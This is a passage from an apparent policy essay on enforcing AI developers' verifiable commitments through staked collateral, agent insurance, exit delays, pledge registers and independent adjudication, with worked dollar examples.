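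*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as that an email assistant will write only to listed addresses, and deposits a reserve before anyone uses the agent. A user who suspects a breach files a challenge with a deposit. A verifier compares the agent's records with hashes the provider published, then decides whether the agent broke the promise. If it did, eligible users receive money from the reserve until it runs out. The method would work better for a claim about which weights a server loaded than for a claim that no secret training took place.

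Insurance has to pay the victims, not the developer that cheated. If an insurer refunded $70 million of a seized $100 million stake, the developer would lose only $30 million, just as if it had offset the rest by selling the token short. An insurer that compensates victims should be able to recover the money from the developer.

*Exit delays* keep a staker from withdrawing its stake before its cheating is discovered. Without a delay, a developer could hold a $100 million stake for a week, at a capital cost of about $190,000, and withdraw it before anyone checked. Budish and colleagues' results support Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawals, which gives honest participants time to communicate during an attack. A long enough delay could be expensive for an AI developer. If a training run might stay hidden for three years, locking up $100 million for that long would cost about $30 million.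 A delay also doesn't prevent short sales, or loans against the stake.

*Limits on reuse* require a record of who has pledged what, which blockchains can make public. For shares or chips, a verifier could use a public register of pledges, like those many countries keep for secured loans, and count only assets that back no other promise. This would remove the incentive to break several commitments at once, but a developer with several honest commitments would need more capital.

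*Separate adjudication* addresses the conflicts of interest and the shared technical flaws. The judges should have no financial interest in the developer or its rivals, and their pay shouldn't depend on the verdict. Some of their evidence should come from outside the developer's attested machines, such as from rerunning sampled work on another maker's hardware. A clean attestation alone shouldn't release the stake. These rules make disputes slower and more expensive, but they prevent one forged report from both hiding cheating and releasing the stake.

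A verifier can accept tied collateral alongside other assets. In the worked example, it could require $80 million in government bonds and also lock up some of the founders' shares. If it could rule out short positions larger than the locked shares, the expected loss on the bonds would be $64 million, which exceeds the $60 million gain even if the shares turned out to be worthless.
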